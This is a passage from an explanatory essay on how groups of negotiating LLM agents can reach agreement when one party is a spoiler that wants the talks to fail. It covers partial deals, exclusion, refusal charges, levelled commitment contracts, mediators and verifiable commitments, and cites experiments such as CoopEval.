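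Rules can also specify when an agent should give up on its current approach. Nakatsu and Wang (2026), in *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation*, tested sales agents against a scripted counterpart that demanded they follow a link to sign a confidentiality agreement, which the agents' rules forbade. The agents got a meeting in none of five runs without a recovery procedure, but in all five with a rule that detected the deadlock, cleared their conversation history and sent a prewritten message.

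This is weak evidence for such rules. The runs without the recovery procedure ended as soon as the program detected the deadlock, so those agents had no chance to resolve it themselves. The researchers also knew the counterpart's acceptance conditions and wrote the message to meet them, whereas no message would satisfy a spoiler.

### Partial deals and exclusion

In a partial deal, the willing parties sign among themselves and leave the others unbound. Spoilers lose out when the others sign, but honest parties with a better alternative do not, and no one has to tell the two apart.

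However, some partial deals are worth nothing. The absent party might own the only suitable site, or the gains might depend on everyone taking part. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares ways to get language models to cooperate, includes a game of the second kind. Each of three players has one point to keep or contribute, and each contribution pays half a point to every player. If all contribute, each ends up with 1.5 points, compared with 1 if nobody does. If only two contribute, they get 1 each and the third gets 2. A deal between two players therefore gains them nothing, and even a player that wants cooperation would rather let the other two contribute.

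Exclusion goes further by removing the suspected spoiler from the talks. Its effect depends on whether the number of votes required also falls. In the example where honest voters accept a proposal with probability 0.8, one spoiler reduces its chance of passing to 51 percent under a four-of-five rule. Excluding the spoiler leaves the chance at 51 percent if the proposal still needs four votes, but raises it to 90 percent if it needs only three. Keeping the spoiler and requiring three votes of five also gives 90 percent, without the risk of excluding the wrong party.

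An excluded party can also obstruct an agreement from outside. The Arusha Accords left the CDR out of Rwanda's new government but contained no strategy for dealing with it. The United States and France had wanted to include it, while the signatories hoped a strong United Nations force would neutralise the extremists. The force that arrived was weaker than its commander thought necessary. An excluded software agent has fewer ways to obstruct, but its principal might return under another name or put pressure on the remaining parties.

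A group may also wrongly exclude an honest party because it demands large concessions for its vote. In the trust-score experiment, some models ranked an honest hard bargainer below the spoiler, so a group that automatically removed its least trusted member would sometimes remove the honest bargainer instead of the spoiler.

### Charging parties for refusing or withdrawing

Charging parties for refusing an offer seems a natural remedy because it penalizes obstruction. Suppose a spoiler gains 20 if the talks break down, an honest party would lose 5 by accepting a bad deal, and either can block the deal by refusing.

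| Charge for refusing | Spoiler | Honest party |
|---|---|---|
| None | Refuses and gains 20 | Refuses and loses nothing |
| 3 | Refuses and gains 17 | Refuses and loses 3 |
| 10 | Refuses and gains 10 | Accepts and loses 5 |
| 25 | Accepts | Accepts and loses 5 |

A charge of 10 silences the honest party and leaves the spoiler unmoved. Raising it to 25 stops the spoiler but still makes the honest party accept a bad deal. With *g* for the spoiler's gain from breakdown and *h* for the honest party's loss from the deal, a charge *c* stops only the spoiler if

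*g* < *c* < *h*.

Such a charge exists only if the bad deal would hurt the honest party more than breakdown would benefit the spoiler. If the honest party would lose 40 from the bad deal, a charge of 25 would work.

Weakening each party's power to block does not help. If a refusal decides the outcome only 40 percent of the time, refusing is worth an average of 8 to the spoiler and 2 to the honest party. Any charge high enough to deter the spoiler from refusing still deters the honest party as well.

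Deposits that parties forfeit when talks fail have the same problem, and also punish parties that voted yes. A large deposit may deter spoilers, but it will also keep poorer parties away. If the forfeited money goes to the other parties, they can profit by making offers that an honest party has to refuse.

A charge does less harm if it applies only to conduct that is rare among honest parties, such as refusing an offer that meets one's own stated demand. A spoiler can avoid both the charge and the test it is based on by making only impossible demands.

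The computer scientists Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser proposed *levelled commitment contracts*, which let either party withdraw by paying a penalty set in advance. The penalty applies only after a deal, so it doesn't pressure anyone to sign. Such a contract lets agents commit early without losing every later opportunity. Suppose a transport company's agent agrees to carry goods for 100, then receives an offer of 130 for the same truck. If the penalty is 20, the company withdraws and comes out 10 ahead, while the customer gets 20 toward finding another truck.

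If the first party to withdraw must pay a penalty, two parties that both want to leave may each wait for the other to go first. A spoiler that signs to wreck the project later will still withdraw if it gains more from the collapse than it has to pay. But since the penalty applies only to parties that have signed, it can be high enough to deter such a spoiler without affecting an honest party that refused the deal.

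### Mediators and parties with unknown aims

In game theory, a *mediator* is a trusted party that receives private messages from the players and then advises them or acts for them. In the five-party negotiation, a mediator could read all the score sheets in confidence and look for a package that meets four thresholds. It would find package B without any party revealing its threshold to a rival. If the parties had agreed in advance to accept the mediator's choice, none of them could vote the package down.

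This requires a mediator that everyone trusts. *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) examines when the parties can replace the mediator with a joint computation. It starts with *secret sharing*, in which each party holds one share of a secret and a certain number of shares together reveal it. Each party would like to see the others' shares and withhold its own.

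Their solution is to hold several rounds. In each round, the shares are real with probability *α* and otherwise worthless, and nobody can tell which until the parties combine them. If anyone withholds a share, the process ends. Suppose a party gets 10 if everyone learns the secret, 40 if it alone does, and nothing if nobody does. Withholding then yields 40*α* on average, which is no better than cooperating if *α* is 0.25 or less.

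This incentive has no effect on a spoiler. For a party that gets 20 when nobody learns the secret, withholding is worth at least 20 whatever *α* is, while cooperating is worth 10.

Abraham and colleagues deal with such parties through a separate requirement. They call a set of strategies *k-resilient* if no group of up to *k* parties can make any of its members better off by deviating. It is *t-immune* if no group of up to *t* parties can make the others worse off by deviating. Strategies that meet both requirements are *(k, t)-robust*. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) compares the *t* parties to faulty machines or adversaries, but notes that they could be perfectly rational and just have unknown preferences, which fits the description of a spoiler.

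Immunity comes from having enough honest parties to finish the computation without the others. Abraham and colleagues show that when *k* and *t* are both 1, seven parties are enough without cryptography, and five are enough with standard cryptographic assumptions. The survey *Computer Science and Game Theory* reports that six are generally not enough without cryptography when the parties don't know each other's payoffs.

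The same requirement helps judge voting rules. Suppose all five parties plan to accept a package in a single vote. The plan is not 1-immune under unanimity, because one refusal leaves the others with no deal. It is 1-immune under a four-of-five rule, because the package passes whichever party refuses. Package B is less secure because it meets only four parties' thresholds. It passes if the fifth party refuses, but fails if the residents refuse too. To be safe against a spoiler whose identity is unknown, the group needs a package that one more party would accept than the rule requires.

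The theorems are about computing an answer, and they don't solve the problem of parties lying when they bargain. The joint computation works only for tasks that self-interested parties could do with a trusted mediator, and in some tasks they would lie even to the mediator. Bargaining parties have a reason to overstate their thresholds, and if several do so, the mediator may conclude that no feasible package exists.

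### Commitments that others can check

The simplest checkable commitment is a conditional one held by a third party. For example, each of the five agents could sign an acceptance of package B that takes effect only when four have signed. No agent then has to concede before the others, and none can promise support and later withhold it. A single spoiler can't stop the other four from signing.

Agents could also commit by showing each other their programs. An agent might run the rule "accept B if the other program contains this rule, and otherwise refuse". Two agents with this program will both accept. Neither can gain by switching to a program that refuses, because the other would then refuse too. Game theorists call a stable combination of such programs a *program equilibrium*.

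These commitments are fragile in practice. A strict comparison fails if two programs do the same thing but are worded differently. Reading a language model's code reveals little about how it will respond to a prompt, so the check would also have to cover its instructions, including confidential ones. The principal could still replace the agent. For most purposes, a signed acceptance or money held in escrow seems more practical, because nobody has to understand how the agent works.

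Verification is better at preventing broken promises than at exposing spoilers. It can confirm that an agent's instructions forbid a price above $16,000, but not that its principal would lose by paying more. A spoiler can also refuse to make any promise others could check.

More reliable commitments could make agreement less likely under unanimity. In Miettinen and Vanberg's model, when five players all make aggressive demands under that rule, the chance of a deal in each round falls from 19 percent to less than 1 percent as *ρ*, the reliability of commitments, rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Under a qualified majority rule, greater reliability doesn't have this effect because nobody makes aggressive commitments. A group that introduces verifiable commitments therefore has a stronger reason to give up unanimity.

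### Tests with language models

Tewolde and colleagues tested several of these procedures with six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four games where each player gains by not cooperating. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they don't. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. The researchers tried every combination of models three times and compared five conditions:

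- In the baseline, the agents played once.
- With repetition, they played the same partners again and could see the last three rounds.
- With reputation, they met new partners each round and could see those partners' recent history.
- With mediation, an agent could let a mediator choose for it, following a published plan that depended on who else had done so.
- With contracts, agents could agree to payments that depended on their actions.

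The agents themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on which to use. In the table, 0 is the payoff when nobody cooperates and 1 is the payoff when everyone does.

| Procedure | Average over all models | After models with low scores lose users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with the partners' own history | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, also with the history of earlier partners | 0.23 | Not calculated |
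| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts and mediation worked best in the mixed population, and reputation helped least. Adding information about earlier partners seemed to make reputation less effective, and shorter histories worked better than longer ones. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models may handle long histories badly.

Contracts benefited some models more than others. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, above the payoff for full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. The researchers say that Claude was sometimes "overly nice". An agent that signs a generous contract can raise the group's total but receive a smaller share of it.

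None of these agents was a spoiler, because the researchers told every agent to maximise its own points. A spoiler might change the outcome. For example, suppose a mediator in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates for both players if both delegate to it, and otherwise refuses to cooperate. A selfish player delegates because it then gets 2 points instead of 1. A spoiler doesn't delegate, so the players don't cooperate and each gets 1, though the mediator still protects the honest player from getting 0.

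A contract could require a player that doesn't cooperate to pay 2 to one that does. Cooperating then earns 2 whatever the other player does, and not cooperating earns 1. The honest player therefore gets 2 even if a spoiler that signed the contract doesn't cooperate, but a spoiler can refuse to sign.

The theory behind the experiment has the same limitation. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can each sustain cooperation among rational players. In their proof, the players stop cooperating once anyone deviates. This threat deters a selfish player, but a spoiler could deviate once to end cooperation for everyone.

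The last column of the table comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to models that score more points. A principal that wants talks to fail would not replace its agent because of a low score, so this column is also less reassuring about spoilers than it looks.

The five-party experiment by Sarker and colleagues included a spoiler, but they tested trust scores and kept the voting rule the same. Anand and Pappas tested their filter against malicious agents, but only in a game about agreeing on a number. Running the five-party game with a three-of-five rule, a default package or conditional signatures would test the remedies in this section more directly.

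### Honest parties that get outvoted

The most serious objection to these procedures is that they also work against a minority with good reasons to refuse. As Miettinen and Vanberg recount, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in the 1960s that requiring more votes makes a decision less likely to harm any given person, but also slower and harder to reach. Only unanimity guarantees that nobody is worse off than without a deal.

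In the earlier example with five parties, a three-of-five rule would protect the group from a single spoiler, but it would also let the company, the ministry and the environmental group pass package A, which leaves the residents 15 points below their threshold.

One remedy is to compensate parties that lose a vote. Package A puts its three supporters 25, 12 and 2 points above their thresholds, a total of 39. If points were money, the supporters could cover the residents' 15-point loss and have 24 left. But parties can overstate their losses. The fifth party, with its threshold of 101, would claim another 36 points because A is worth only 65 to it. The claims would then total 51, more than the supporters gain, and the spoiler could again veto the package. Compensation therefore has to depend on losses that others can check, such as the market value of a house.

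Another remedy is to allow vetoes on a few matters and decide everything else by majority. For example, the villagers below the dam could veto the flooding of their homes but not the choice of building contractor. This works best if the parties list the protected matters before they know which packages are on offer, since otherwise each will want to protect whatever it is about to lose.

Stedman's approach relied on outside powers to judge whether a demand is legitimate. The result then depends on who judges, and critics of the term "spoiler" have argued that outside powers judge in their own interest. In commercial negotiations, a company that runs the platform and earns a fee on every deal would be a poor judge for the same reason.

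Another problem with automated talks is that a principal may not know its agent has lost a vote until the deal binds it. A short delay before the deal takes effect would give the principal time to raise an objection with a human reviewer. The delay would also give a spoiler another chance to obstruct, but allowing the reviewer to block the deal only if it violates a protected right would limit that chance.

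Payoffs alone don't determine which refusals deserve protection. Villagers who would lose their homes to a new project and a contractor who would lose business to it could both score 70 if nobody agrees and 30 if the others go ahead. Most people would give only the villagers a veto, because they think people have a right to their homes but not to be free from competition. An agent can apply this distinction if its instructions include it, but it can't infer it from the scores.
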